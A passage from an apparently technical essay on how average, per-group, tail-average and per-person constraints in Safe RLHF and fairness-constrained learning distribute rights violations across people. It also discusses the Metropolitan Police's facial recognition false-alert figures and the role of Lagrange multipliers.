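Other researchers have changed Safe RLHF in ways that might seem to rule out compensation. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) hold back some prompts for a final safety test. They use the responses to compute an upper bound that the true average cost has only a small, chosen probability of exceeding. If the bound is above the limit, the algorithm reports that it found no solution. In 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and an allowed failure rate of 10%, it never returned a model that broke the limit.

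The guarantee still concerns the average cost. Suppose a model's responses have a cost of −10 on half of all prompts and 5 on the other half. With 4,000 test prompts, the upper bound on the average at 90% confidence is about −2.35, so the model passes the test even though half its responses are unsafe. More test prompts would only strengthen the evidence that the average is negative.

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, do use max(·, 0), but they apply it after averaging. Their penalty is

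λ × max(average C − d, 0)

with a fixed λ and a limit d. The order matters, because in the two-prompt example with a limit of zero, the average is −2.5 and the penalty is therefore zero. They acknowledge that their method enforces safety on average and not for each response, and argue that a limit on every response would make training brittle. They also prove that a penalty of at least R_max / ε, where R_max is the largest possible reward, keeps the average cost within ε of the limit. This is the same kind of ratio that Bajgar and Horenovsky use to set their penalty.

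The method's cost scale does restrict compensation. Pandit and colleagues train a classifier whose costs run from 0 for safe to 1 for unsafe, so a response can never be more than d below the limit, d. With a limit of 0.1, it takes nine perfectly safe responses to offset one that is certainly unsafe, and at most a tenth of all responses can have a cost of 1. The problem is then an ordinary summed budget. Human judges who compared responses to 1,172 prompts found this method's response less harmful 677 times and Safe RLHF's 455 times, with 40 ties. Since the method changes both the cost model and the penalty, we can't tell from the comparison which change helped.

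A third approach gives more weight to the worst responses. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's whole distribution of costs with that of the model before safety training. One version counts only the highest costs, so it targets the tail average, which is the average cost among the worst share of responses. On the model Qwen2.5-3B, 97% of this version's responses were safe, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF with its average limit set at −10, even though this version's average cost was higher. A version that weighted all costs equally did no better than Safe RLHF, at 92%. The tail-weighted version's responses won helpfulness comparisons less often, so some of the extra safety came from being less helpful.

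All these limits also depend on the cost model's zero point. If the model scores every response one unit too low, each response adds a unit of false credit. In experiments on models that handle both images and text, *Safety as a Budget* (2026) found that the multiplier's behavior depended on the bias of an off-the-shelf scorer, not on the chosen budget. Researchers can correct this bias by checking the scorer against a few hundred labeled responses. With this correction and a change that kept the training algorithm from canceling the multiplier, 4.8% of responses were harmful, compared with 8.9% under standard training.

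### What a rectified sum still allows

Rectifying the costs does not stop violations from being concentrated on a few people. In the original running example no cost is negative, so rectification changes nothing, and with a budget of 10, all 10 violations still fall on the minority. More generally, one response with a rectified cost of 5 uses as much of a positive budget as ten responses with a rectified cost of 0.5 each.

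A limit of zero would leave no violations to concentrate on particular people, but training does not fully achieve it. Peng and colleagues cap their penalty, at 80 in the Llama run, and a capped penalty acts as a fixed weight on violations. The remaining violations can therefore be as concentrated as under a budget.

Counting prompts also differs from counting people, because one person may send thousands of prompts and the victim of a harmful response may have sent none, as when someone asks the system for a stranger's home address. The 8.54% of Llama's responses that remained unsafe could harm many people once or a few people repeatedly. To control how that harm is distributed, designers would have to rectify costs separately for each group or train against a limit for each person.

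### Equal averages, different episodes

Even when costs are never negative, an average limit can let cases without violations offset cases with them, as in Tetteh and Fleming's simulated runs. Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, measured this in Craftax, a survival game in which an agent gathers resources and fights monsters. In one of their tasks, killing a harmless creature such as a cow is a violation but also an easy way to get food. Without ethical training, the agent killed harmless creatures in 95% of episodes (playthroughs).

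The training methods compared include a fixed weight on violations, a limit on average violations with a multiplier, and a score that judges each episode separately. When the per-episode score allows one violation, it is roughly the game reward minus the number of kills for episodes with at most one kill. After a second kill, the game reward adds almost nothing to the score. An episode with a game reward of 34 therefore scores about 33 with one kill and about −2 with two.

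All the methods offered the same trade-off between average reward and average violations. Singh and colleagues then compared agents with similar average rewards, over about 2,400 episodes each:

| Training | Average reward | Episodes with any kill | Episodes with more than one | Average kills in the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-episode score, one kill allowed | 34.2 | 56% | 0.4% | 1.04 |
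| Average limit of 0.5 kills | 34.3 | 48% | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Fixed weight | 35.3 | 76% | 13.8% | 2.20 |

The agent with the fixed weight looks much worse than the others, but part of its heavier tail comes from killing almost twice as often overall. The other two agents can be compared more fairly because they killed at nearly the same rate. Of these, the agent with the per-episode score killed in more episodes but hardly ever killed twice in the same episode, so its kills were spread more evenly. The difference is small on this task, but it seems to come from the score, because an agent that could see its running totals but had an ordinary weighted score did not show the same restraint.

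The gap was much larger in a second task, where each unit of wood cut beyond a quota of eight is a violation. At similar average rewards of about 34.5, the worst tenth of episodes averaged 1.14 violations under the per-episode score and 3.73 under the average limit. More than one violation occurred in 10% of episodes under the per-episode score and 55% under the average limit. This result is less reliable, because the agent with the per-episode score had little incentive to use its allowance and one training run on this task collapsed. With only one game and three runs per method, the study can show that methods with similar average rewards can differ greatly in their worst episodes, but not how large the difference would be elsewhere.

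Singh and colleagues still recommend the simpler average limit in cases like electricity use, where a quiet hour makes up for a busy one.

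## Limits for groups, named and unnamed

Rectifying costs stops one person's safety from offsetting a violation of someone else's right, but in the running example all 10 violations still fall on the 20 minority members. The most direct way to protect them is to give each group its own limit.

### A budget for each group

With a 1% limit on the average risk in each group, the majority has a budget of 9.8 expected violations and the minority has 0.2. Nobody belongs to both groups, so the system solves two separate knapsack problems. Every majority member has a gain of 1, so the majority's budget yields 9.8 however the system distributes it. In the minority, all 0.2 goes to the two people with a gain of 9 and yields 1.8. The total gain is 11.6, compared with 42 under the summed budget.

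The other eighteen minority members now face no risk. The two at the top share a total risk of 0.2, and the system gains equally from giving each of them a 10% risk or one of them a 20% risk. Either outcome is far better for them than the certain violation they faced before, but one person's risk can still be twenty times the group's average.

The expected number of violations is still 10, but the group limits have moved 9.8 of them from the minority to the majority. The argument for the limits is that the minority's average risk falls from 50% to 1%, while the majority's rises only from zero to 1%. Anyone who cares only about the number of violations will still think group limits wasteful, because under a summed budget the system could have gained the same 11.6 from only 1.3 violations, all of them against the two people at the top.

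The two limits also have different multipliers, 1 for the majority and 9 for the minority, so allowing one more expected violation against the minority improves the system's performance nine times as much as allowing one more against the majority. Designers who want better performance will be most tempted to relax the limit that protects the people most at risk. They may also find it hard to check whether that limit holds. In a single period, a group of 20 has either no violations or a rate of at least 5%, so it takes many periods to tell an expected rate of 1% from one of 2%.

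### A ceiling or equality

A per-group limit sets a ceiling for each group, whereas much of the research on fairness in machine learning aims for equality between groups. Some work on bandit learning also tries to equalize groups' average costs. In the running example, equality combined with a summed budget of 10 gives the same solution as the two ceilings, because neither group's average can then exceed 1%. But equality alone would allow the system to violate all 1,000 people's rights, for a gain of 1,052, because it would be treating both groups equally.

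Equality can also make some people worse off without helping anyone. Suppose poor records keep the minority's average from falling below 5%, while the majority's average is 1%. The system can equalize them by raising the majority's average to 5%, which would add 39.2 violations and gain the system 39.2. A ceiling never requires raising a group's average.

To limit the gap between groups, Xu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Adapting Static Fairness to Sequential Decision-Making*, divide the benefits each group receives over time by the group's demand for them, and require that the highest ratio exceed the lowest by no more than a threshold δ. Under this formula, taking benefits away from the best-off group counts the same as helping the worst-off one.

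Their work does show why the order of averaging matters for any group limit. In their example, a bank first rejects one blue applicant and 100 red applicants, then approves 100 blue applicants and one red applicant. Both groups have the same approval rate at each step, 0% and then 100%, but overall the bank has approved 99% of blue applicants and 1% of red ones. Designers who average a group's monthly violation rates, instead of dividing all its violations by all its cases, can miss a similar disparity.

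An alternative to equality is to make the worst-off group as well off as possible. Eaton, Hussing and colleagues (2025) argue in *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces* that this is better for every group than equalizing rewards, though strictly their argument shows only that no group does worse. If some policy gives every group the same average cost c, then a policy that minimizes the worst-off group's cost must bring that cost to c or lower, and every other group's cost is no higher than that.

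Williamson and Menon (2019), in *Fairness risk measures*, include a similar idea in their axioms for measuring unfairness between groups. Their monotonicity axiom requires that if every group does at least as badly under one policy as under another, the measure must be at least as high for the first policy. The gap between groups violates this axiom, because harming the better-off group narrows the gap.

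Gaps between groups still matter. If one group bears five times the risk of another, the system may be discriminating even when both groups are under their ceilings, and some people regard discrimination as a wrong in its own right. A designer who agrees can limit both each group's risk and the gap between groups.

### Combinations of groups

Whatever form the limit takes, someone has to choose the groups. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel et al., 2017) describes a classifier that accepts all Black men and all white women and rejects all Black women and all white men. If race and gender are independent and evenly split, it accepts half of each race and half of each gender, so it looks fair when race and gender are checked separately. The paper calls this fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favor a party.

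The effect can be stronger when the groups are small. Suppose that 20% of 1,000 people are Black, 20% are women, and the two attributes are independent. Designers limit the average rate of violation to 1% for each race and each gender:

| | Women | Men | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 2 of 40 (5%) | 0 of 160 (0%) | 2 of 200 (1%) |
| White | 0 of 160 (0%) | 8 of 640 (1.25%) | 8 of 800 (1%) |
| All | 2 of 200 (1%) | 8 of 800 (1%) | 10 of 1,000 (1%) |

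All four limits hold, but Black women's rights are violated at five times the permitted rate. A system that gained even slightly more from violating Black women's rights than anyone else's would produce this distribution, in which all the violations allowed for Black people and all those allowed for women fall on the same 40 people.

This also happens unintentionally. Kearns and colleagues found similar violations after applying standard machine-learning methods to real data. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports that common fairness algorithms often satisfy limits on single attributes while substantially violating them for combinations of attributes.

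Designers could add a limit for the people who belong to every group in a given combination, but the number of combinations grows very quickly. With d overlapping groups, there are up to 2^d combinations, so eighteen groups give up to 262,144.

Even checking so many limits is difficult. Kearns and colleagues prove that it is essentially as hard as a well-known learning problem. An auditor can train a model to predict, from protected attributes alone, whose rights the system violates. If the model predicts better than chance, the people it picks out, or the people it leaves out, form a group with an unusual rate. No known method does this efficiently in every case, and there are strong theoretical reasons to think that none exists. But ordinary learning methods often work in practice. Kearns and colleagues trained classifiers on a dataset about crime in American communities, with 18 protected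 attributes. The classifiers roughly equalized false positive rates across a very large class of groups and still made useful predictions.

Their definition of fairness gives small groups little protection, though. It multiplies a group's share of the population by the difference between the group's violation rate and the overall rate, and requires the product to be at most γ. In the running example under a summed budget, the minority makes up 2% of the population and has a rate of 50%, compared with 1% overall. The product is 0.02 × 0.49 = 0.0098, so the system would pass with γ = 0.01, even though it violates the rights of half the minority.

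The weighting exists because data on small groups are scarce. With it, the data an auditor needs grows only in proportion to d. *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing*, by Monteiro Paes, Suresh and colleagues, studies how to find the largest gap between groups and reports that the requirement grows exponentially with the number of attributes if the weighting is dropped. The two results are consistent, because an auditor who wants to know about a tiny group has to find enough of its members.

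Designers also cannot limit actual violations for every possible group. As Kearns and colleagues note, any imperfect classifier is unfair to the group of people it misclassifies. Likewise, the people whose rights a system has violated form a group with a violation rate of 100%. So designers have to define groups in advance, or limit expected violations instead of actual ones.

### Enforcing thousands of limits at once

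Eaton and colleagues extend this work from single classifications to reinforcement learning, where a system makes a sequence of decisions. They set minimum rewards instead of the maximum costs used in the running example, but the same method handles both. Each state of the decision process belongs to one or more groups, and any reward the system earns there goes to all of them. The system maximizes the total reward while giving every group at least α.

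Giving each of 262,144 groups its own multiplier and updating them one by one would be slow. Eaton and colleagues set up a game between a learner, which chooses policies, and a regulator, which chooses prices. In the simplest version, they repeat three steps:

1. The regulator looks at the average of the learner's policies so far and finds the group furthest below its floor.
2. It puts the maximum price, C, on that group and zero on all the others. If no group is below its floor, every price is zero.
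3. The learner solves an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which rewards to the groups the regulator has picked count for more, in line with the average of the prices so far.

The result is a mixture of all the learner's policies, from which the system draws one at random. The regulator doesn't have to list the groups if it has a search method that can find the worst-off one. For two other versions, which add random noise to the regulator's choice, Eaton and colleagues prove that the number of rounds depends on the logarithm of the number of groups. For 2^d groups, this logarithm is proportional to d, so doubling the number of groups adds little work. One of these versions requires a small number of states, and the other requires groups with a suitable structure, such as combinations of yes-or-no attributes. The simple version works for any groups but has no useful guarantee of speed.

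The experiment covered only the simple version, on a small artificial network where moving between nodes earns rewards. Without floors, the best policy is to go to a node in the most rewarding group and stay there. With a floor of 0.04 per step, all the groups reached the floor within a few rounds. As the floor rose, the total reward fell and the groups' rewards converged. The network had only three groups, which did not overlap, so the experiment tests the basic mechanism but not whether it can handle thousands of combinations.

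#### Why they rectify the limits

A mixture of policies can meet a limit even if some of the policies break it. Suppose the minority's average violation rate is limited to 1%, and one policy gives a rate of 2% while another gives zero. If the system chooses between them with a coin toss, the expected rate is 1%, which meets the limit. But if it tosses the coin once and keeps the chosen policy for a year, the minority has a 50% chance of facing twice the permitted rate all year.

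Eaton and colleagues respond with the same function as Peng and colleagues, max(·, 0), which counts a group's shortfall below its floor but gives no credit for a surplus. When the regulator adds up the rounds of training, a group's surplus in one round therefore cannot cancel its shortfall in another.

The formal constraint is weaker than this suggests because, like the penalty in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, it averages over the mixture before rectifying. Eaton and colleagues note that it permits exactly the same mixtures as the original limit. The coin toss between 2% and zero still passes, since its average is 1%. To rule it out, designers would have to rectify each policy's excess separately and then average. If that average were limited to zero, every policy in the mixture would have to meet the group limits on its own.

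### Groups that nobody has listed

All these methods require designers to know which attributes define the groups. People may also be vulnerable because of something nobody has recorded, such as an unusual illness or a dispute with a particular company. Designers can limit the tail average, which is the average level of violations among the worst-treated share α of the population, to protect such groups without identifying them.

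Let n be the population and k = αn the number of people in that share. The limit is

(1/k) × (sum of the k highest x_i) ≤ d

This keeps the average cost of every group with at least k members to d or less. To prove it, take any group G with m members, where m is at least k. Then

average over G ≤ average of the m highest x_i ≤ average of the k highest x_i ≤ d

The first step holds because no m people can have a higher total than the m people with the highest costs. The second holds because the people added in going from the k highest costs to the m highest have costs no higher than those already included, so the average cannot rise. The last step is the limit itself.

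Conversely, if every group of at least k people has an average of d or less, the tail average is also within the limit, because the k worst-treated people are themselves a group of size k. In the running example, a limit on the worst 2% covers every group of 20 or more people, including the minority and any group of that size defined by a combination of attributes. There are about 3.4 × 10^41 groups of exactly 20.

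With α at 100%, the tail average is the average over everyone, so limiting it is the same as setting a summed budget. With k = 1, it is the highest individual cost, and the limit applies to each person. Designers can choose anything in between, depending on the smallest group they want to protect. (Generalized Gini welfare, which researchers use for dividing scarce help, also ranks people by how badly off they are, but can give some weight to every rank.)

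#### What the optimizer does with a tail limit

A 1% limit on the average risk of the 20 people most at risk lets their risks add up to 20%. One person could therefore have a 20% risk, as long as everyone else had none.

Whether the system would choose this depends on the gains. For any gains, one best solution gives the same risk to everyone down to some place in the ranking and no risk to anyone below it. In the running example, the main candidates are these:

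| Who bears the risk | Risk for each | Total gain |
|---|---|---|
| One person with gain 9 | 20% | 1.8 |
| Both people with gain 9 | 10% | 1.8 |
| The whole minority | 1% | 0.72 |
| Everyone | 1% | 10.52 |

The system does best by giving everyone a 1% risk. Once the worst-treated 20 people each have a 1% risk, it can give the other 980 the same risk without raising the tail average, and it gains far more from these 980 together than from the two people at the top. It would prefer to put a 20% risk on one person only if its gain from that person were above about 55. A limit on the tail average therefore encourages an even spread, but one person who is valuable enough to the system can still bear the whole allowance.

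The total gain of 10.52 is lower than the 11.6 under the two group limits because every other group of 20 is also protected, such as one made up of the two people at the top and any eighteen members of the majority.

#### Training with a tail limit

An optimizer doesn't have to sort the whole population at every step. The tail average equals the lowest value, over all thresholds ρ, of

ρ + (1/α) × average of max(x_i − ρ, 0)

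The second term counts only costs above ρ, so it is a rectifier with an adjustable zero point. If one person has a risk of 0.2 and the rest have none, the best threshold ρ is zero. The average x_i is 0.0002, and dividing it by 0.02 gives a tail average of 0.01.

The formula requires each person's risk of a violation, but designers usually observe only the violations that occurred. If all 1,000 people have an independent 1% risk, the system will violate the rights of about 10 of them. The worst-treated 20 will include those 10, so their observed violation rate will be about 50%, even though nobody's risk was above 1%. Applying the limit to observed violations would therefore be much stricter than applying it to risk, and would penalize bad luck as well as unequal risks.

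### The origins of the tail limit

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, proved a guarantee of this kind that holds even when it is unknown who belongs to each group or how many groups there are. They were concerned that systems such as speech recognizers can have low average errors but serve minorities badly. Dissatisfied users then leave, so the next model has less data about them and performs even worse for them, and the minority shrinks further. In one simulation with two groups of equal initial size, one had almost disappeared after 500 rounds.

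Their method considers every way of reweighting the population within a certain distance of the actual one, and minimizes the average loss under the worst reweighting. If a group makes up a share α of the population, a distance of (1/α − 1)² is enough to include a reweighting that counts only that group. The worst-case average loss is therefore at least as high as the group's own average loss, so keeping the worst case low also keeps the group's loss low. Designers need to know only the size of the smallest group they want to protect.

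They measure distance with chi-squared divergence, which leads to a formula that ignores losses below a threshold and squares the amounts above it. One very large loss then counts for more than several moderate losses with the same total, whereas they count equally in the tail average if they all fall in the tail.

Williamson and Menon brought the tail average into fairness research from finance, where it measures the losses in an investor's worst cases. They apply it to the average losses of listed groups. When they treat each case as its own group, it becomes the average of the k worst losses, which is the form used in the proof above. They also connect its two extremes to political philosophy, matching a focus on only the worst-off group to John Rawls's maximin principle and a focus on only the average to John Harsanyi's impartial observer.

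Hashimoto and colleagues tested their method on an autocomplete system. They had 1,000 online workers copy tweets in either African-American or Standard-American English and say how satisfied they were. They used the answers to simulate how the user base would change over time. When African-American English was the minority dialect, its users' median satisfaction rose from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share who would keep using the system rose from 70% to 85%. Both figures fell slightly for Standard-American English users.

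They nevertheless call the method unsuitable for high-stakes decisions about loans, crime or admissions, because the people it protects may not be the groups who have suffered historical discrimination. Their guarantee is tightest when everyone in a group has the same loss. When a well-treated group contains a few badly treated people, the method may focus on those few instead of the group with the worst average loss. This is a defect if the aim is to correct discrimination against a known group, but much less of one if the aim is to protect anyone whose rights the system often violates.

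False data can also look like a mistreated minority. If someone files many false complaints, for example, a system with a tail limit may give up reward to reduce harms that never happened.

### False alerts in London

Live facial recognition in London meets an overall limit on errors by a wide margin, but the remaining errors fall mostly on one group. The Metropolitan Police compares the faces of passersby with a watchlist, and officers may stop people whom the system flags. The force's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) summarizes its report on the year to September 2025. The cameras scanned more than three million faces and produced 10 false alerts, a rate of 0.0003%. Officers did not stop four of the people flagged in error and spoke to the other six for under five minutes each. They arrested no one because of a false alert.

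National guidance from the College of Policing suggests a false alert rate of 0.1% or less in most scenarios. For three million faces, this would allow about 3,000 false alerts, 300 times as many as occurred.

Eight of the 10 people were Black, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The force replied that this was "based on a very small sample size" and that any demographic imbalances were not statistically significant. Jasleen Chaggar of the campaign group Big Brother Watch called the 80% figure "disturbing".

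A 0.1% ceiling for each ethnic group would hardly change anything. Black people's rate would exceed it only if they made up fewer than 8,000 of the three million faces. A limit on the gap between groups could matter more, but measuring the gap requires knowing how many of the faces belonged to Black people. The table shows the results for four possible shares, treating the alerts as independent:

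| Black people's share of faces scanned | Their false-alert rate relative to everyone else's | Chance of 8 or more out of 10 if the true rates were equal |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16 times | 0.008% |
| 40% | 6 times | 1.2% |
| 50% | 4 times | 5.5% |
| 60% | 2.7 times | 17% |

Ten alerts are enough to detect a large gap but too few to estimate its size with any precision. The force's statement about significance is convincing only if Black people made up around half of the faces or more. That is possible in some places, since the force says it focuses the cameras on areas with more crime.

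Biometric Update's *Met police director says live facial recognition beats accuracy expectation* reports on tests by the UK's National Physical Laboratory, which varied the similarity score needed for an alert. At 0.6, the results suggested about one false alert per 6,000 faces, and at 0.64 there were none. At 0.58 and 0.56, false matches were more common, and the system made them more often for Black people than for others. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* says that the force typically uses 0.64 and never goes below 0.6, and that the laboratory found the system balanced by ethnicity and gender at these settings. But a test with no false matches cannot show that false matches would be evenly distributed, and the 10 alerts on London's streets show that some do occur.

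The false-alert rate also leaves out much of what people object to. A false alert counts as one error whether officers ignore it or act on it. The South West Londoner reports that in February 2024, before the period the report covers, officers held Shaun Thompson for 30 minutes after a false match. They also demanded fingerprint scans and threatened him with arrest, although he had shown them several identity documents. Big Brother Watch objects to the scanning itself, but the rate doesn't reflect any harm to the millions of people who are scanned and set off no alert.

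A false-alert rate also depends on its denominator. The South West Londoner reports a rate of 0.56% for 2025, which appears to be the share of alerts that were false, not the share of faces scanned. This rate excludes people who walk past without triggering an alert, so scanning larger crowds does not by itself make the system look safer.

The rate could change if the police lowered the threshold. Lindsey Chiswick, who leads the force's work on facial recognition, suggested in 2024 that they might do so in an emergency such as an ongoing terrorist attack. Lowering it far enough would return the system to settings at which the laboratory found more false matches for Black people.

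## A separate limit for each person

Under a tail limit, one person can still bear the whole allowance if the system gains enough from violating that person's right. Designers can rule this out by giving each person a separate limit. In the running example, this means x_i ≤ 0.01 for each of the 1,000 people.

Every violation increases the reward, and no one's limit depends on what happens to anyone else, so the system raises each x_i to its limit of 0.01. The expected total is 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 violations, the same as under the other limits, and the gain is 0.01 × 1,052 = 10.52.

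| Limit at 1% | Average risk, two with gain 9 | Average risk, eighteen with gain 3 | Average risk, majority | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summed budget | 100% | 44% | 0% | 42 |
| Per-group limits | 10% | 0% | 1% | 11.6 |
| Per-person limits | 1% | 1% | 1% | 10.52 |

Most of the lost gain comes from protecting the minority as a group. Protecting each of its members as well costs only another 1.08.

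A person's risk also no longer depends on how useful the violation would be. If the gain from violating one minority member's rights rose from 9 to 9,000, that member's risk would stay at 1%, whereas under the tail limit it would be 20%. Designers could also set a stricter limit for people whom a disclosure would hurt far more than most, such as someone hiding from a violent ex-partner.

The objection that group limits waste violations applies here too. To gain 42 with equal per-person limits, designers would have to raise each limit to 42/1,052, or about 4%, and the expected number of violations would rise from 10 to about 40. But nobody would face more than a 4% risk, while the summed budget makes violations certain for two people. The disagreement is about whether 30 more violations, spread across many people as small risks, are worse than leaving a few people with no protection.

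### A price for each person

With a multiplier for each limit, the optimizer maximizes

Σ g_i x_i − Σ λ_i (x_i − 0.01)

As before, the optimizer sets x_i to 1 if the multiplier λ_i is below g_i and to 0 if it is above. A risk of 0.01 is optimal only when λ_i equals g_i, so the multipliers are 1 for each majority member, 3 for each of the eighteen and 9 for each of the two at the top.

Each multiplier is the gain per unit of added risk from relaxing one person's limit. Raising a limit from 1% to 2% adds 0.01 to the total gain for a majority member and 0.09 for one of the two. The multiplier therefore measures how much protecting a person reduces the total gain, not how grave the violation is, which is the same for all 1,000 people.

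When recorded costs differ, each person's multiplier is g_i / c_i, the same ratio that ranks people under a summed budget. A list of these multipliers therefore shows whom a summed budget would sacrifice first. Designers can use the list to find out who needs the closest protection, but it also shows whose limits are most tempting to relax.

Chamon and Ribeiro (2020) computed such multipliers for real individuals in *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning*. They trained a small neural network on census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Without a limit, reversing the recorded gender changed about 8% of the network's predictions on the test data. They then required each individual's prediction to stay nearly the same under this reversal, and it did for over 99% of the test data. Non-white people, people born outside the United States and married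 people were markedly more common among the 20% of individuals with the largest multipliers. The limit concerned only gender, and Chamon and Ribeiro attribute the pattern to other prejudices that correlate with sexism.

### When there are too many people to list

Nobody can work out a billion multipliers by hand, but training can adjust them. Ramirez, Hounie and colleagues (2025), in *Feasible Learning*, put a limit on the loss of every case in the training data, where the loss measures how badly the model does on that case. Their algorithm repeats three steps:

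1. It takes a batch of cases and computes the model's loss on each.
2. It replaces each case's multiplier λ_i with max(λ_i + η × (loss − limit), 0), where η is a small step size. This is the usual multiplier update, applied to each case separately.
3. It updates the model to reduce the losses, weighting each case by its multiplier.

Cases that stay over their limits gain more and more weight. Cases comfortably within their limits drop to a weight of zero and have no effect on training until they go over again. The extra work is negligible for a large model, since each case adds only one number to store and update.

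Bad data can also produce a large multiplier. Ramirez and colleagues found that mislabeled examples tended to get large multipliers, because a model that has learned the right pattern keeps giving answers that don't match the wrong labels. And if no model can meet the limit for some case, that case's multiplier grows without bound and can disrupt the whole training run. With a limit for every person, one false record could similarly make the system fit that record at everyone else's expense.

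These multipliers exist only for cases in the training data, so a new person has none. Boero, Nixon and Ribeiro (2026), in *Learning Samples Importance*, therefore trained a second network to predict the multiplier from a case's features. They tested it on new cases by comparing its predictions with multipliers computed separately. Given one case whose limit constrained the model and one whose limit did not, the network predicted a higher multiplier for the first 88% to 94% of the time on three tasks, and 71% of the time on a fourth. On handwritten digits, an ambiguous seven that resembled a one got a large multiplier, and a clear zero got only small ones.

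However, the shared network enforced limits less strictly. On a power-grid task with hundreds of limits per case, its average violation was 2.7%, compared with 0.5% when each case had its own multiplier. Its power schedules also cost 3.6% less than the reference solutions, probably because they broke the limits by more.

A multiplier function can protect people as individuals only to the extent that its inputs differ between them. In the running example, a network whose only input is group membership has to give all 20 minority members the same multiplier. That multiplier settles at 9, which gives the per-group solution, although the designers asked for a limit on each person. If everybody had the same multiplier, the result would be the summed budget.

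### Limits that hold everywhere

Boero, Hounie and colleagues (2026), in *Everywhere Learning*, work out a general theory of such limits. They minimize an average loss while requiring that

loss on case z ≤ c, with probability one

which means that the exceptions, if there are any, have a total probability of zero. They call this a pointwise limit. An average limit lets some cases exceed c, and the problem gets worse when there are several requirements. Suppose a system invades the privacy of a third of its users, censors another third and falsely accuses the rest. Each of the three averages can be within its limit even though every user suffers one of the violations.

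A stricter average limit does not necessarily reduce the largest violations. In *Every Sample Counts*, Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026) fine-tuned small language models with either an average limit or pointwise limits, which apply to each case separately. When they tightened the average limit on a search-ranking task, the largest violations remained, because an average limit has a single multiplier that gives easy and hard cases the same weight. On a safety task, the worst 5% of cases averaged 0.31 with an average limit and 0.09 with pointwise limits. The model with pointwise limits refused every harmful test prompt, and its win rate on ordinary instructions fell by 5%. When an average limit was used to reach the same refusal rate, the win rate fell by 9%.

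On these two tasks, the pointwise limits also gave better results on the main objective than average limits. On a third task, deciding when to call a software tool, the average limit did slightly better. The better results can't be an effect of the limits alone, because any model that keeps every case under a limit also keeps the average under it. They must come from how well the training worked, how well the models carried over to new data, or differences in where the researchers set the limits.

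#### Rare cases get more weight

In *Everywhere Learning*, the multiplier for a case is a ratio:

λ(z) = P(z) / D(z)

D(z) is how often the case occurs, and P(z) is how much the best achievable result depends on the limit there. In the running example, the 980 majority members make up 0.98 of the population. Their limits have a P of 0.98 × 1 = 0.98, and dividing by 0.98 gives a multiplier of 1. The two people at the top make up 0.002 of the population, and their limits have a P of 0.002 × 9 = 0.018. Their limits affect the total far less than the majority's do, but dividing by 0.002 gives a multiplier of 9. The multipliers give rare cases with demanding limits more weight in training, as if those cases were more common than they are.

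This creates a difficulty, because a system learns from a finite sample. If the sample happens to miss a rare case, nothing in the training enforces that case's limit. Boero and colleagues prove that the error in the estimated optimum stays below a bound of the form

2ζ₀ + γζ

where ζ₀ and ζ shrink as the sample grows and γ is the largest multiplier at the true optimum. If the multipliers have no upper bound, no such guarantee holds for every population.

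They give a small example in which learning can be arbitrarily slow. A system chooses a number θ and its loss is (θ − 1)², which is lowest at θ = 1. But θ must not exceed any x that can occur, and x varies between 0 and 1. In terms of people, θ could be the amount of detail that the system discloses about everyone, and x the most that a given person accepts. Since some people accept almost nothing, the right answer is θ = 0, with a loss of 1. A system that has seen only N people sets θ to the lowest x among them.

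If tolerance is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the lowest x among 1,000 people is about 0.001, and the error soon becomes tiny. Now suppose that very sensitive people are extremely rare, so that the share of people who accept less than x is e^(1 − 1/x). The lowest x among N people is then about 1/(1 + ln N):

| People seen | Detail disclosed, even spread | Detail disclosed, sensitive people very rare |
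|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.13 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 0.07 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.000000001 | 0.05 |

With a million times as much data, the error is still more than a third of its original size. Making the most sensitive people even rarer slows the learning further, and there is no limit to how slow it can get. All the weight P is on the single point x = 0, which has probability zero, so the multiplier there is infinite.

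The example is less alarming when measured by how many people the system wrongs. The chance that the next person is more sensitive than all N people before them is 1/(N + 1), whatever the distribution. After a million people, the system therefore breaks the limit for about one person in a million in both columns. The slow improvement is in how badly it treats that person. The theory likewise guarantees that the limits will hold for all but a small share of cases, so a limit meant for every person becomes a limit for nearly every person when a system has to learn it from data.

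### What happens when designers cap the multipliers

Since large multipliers are the source of the trouble, an obvious remedy is to cap them. In code this takes one line, which replaces any multiplier above γ with γ. Boero and colleagues prove that training with capped multipliers corresponds to a different problem, in which the system may exceed any limit if it pays for doing so:

minimize average loss + γ × average slack, subject to loss on case z ≤ c + slack on case z

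To see why, consider what a little slack on one case does. It costs γ per unit and improves the result by λ per unit. If the multiplier is below γ, slack is not worth its price and the limit holds. If the multiplier would be above γ, slack is a bargain, and the optimizer keeps buying it until the multiplier comes down to γ or there is nothing more to gain. (The two problems have the same optimal value when the problem is convex. For neural networks there can be a gap, which shrinks as the model becomes more flexible.)

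A linear penalty like this tends to relax a few limits by a lot and leave the others alone. It relaxes the limits for the cases with the highest ratio P(z) / D(z), which matter most to the optimum relative to how often they occur. Slack for rare cases adds little to the penalty, because the penalty applies to the average. A given amount of slack for 0.2% of the population adds one five-hundredth as much as the same slack for everyone.

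With a 1% limit for each person, the running example gives these results:

| Cap on the multipliers | Whose limits give way | Expected violations | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Nobody's | 10 | 10.52 |
| 5 | The two with gain 9 | 11.98 | 28.34 |
| 2 | All 20 minority members | 29.8 | 81.8 |

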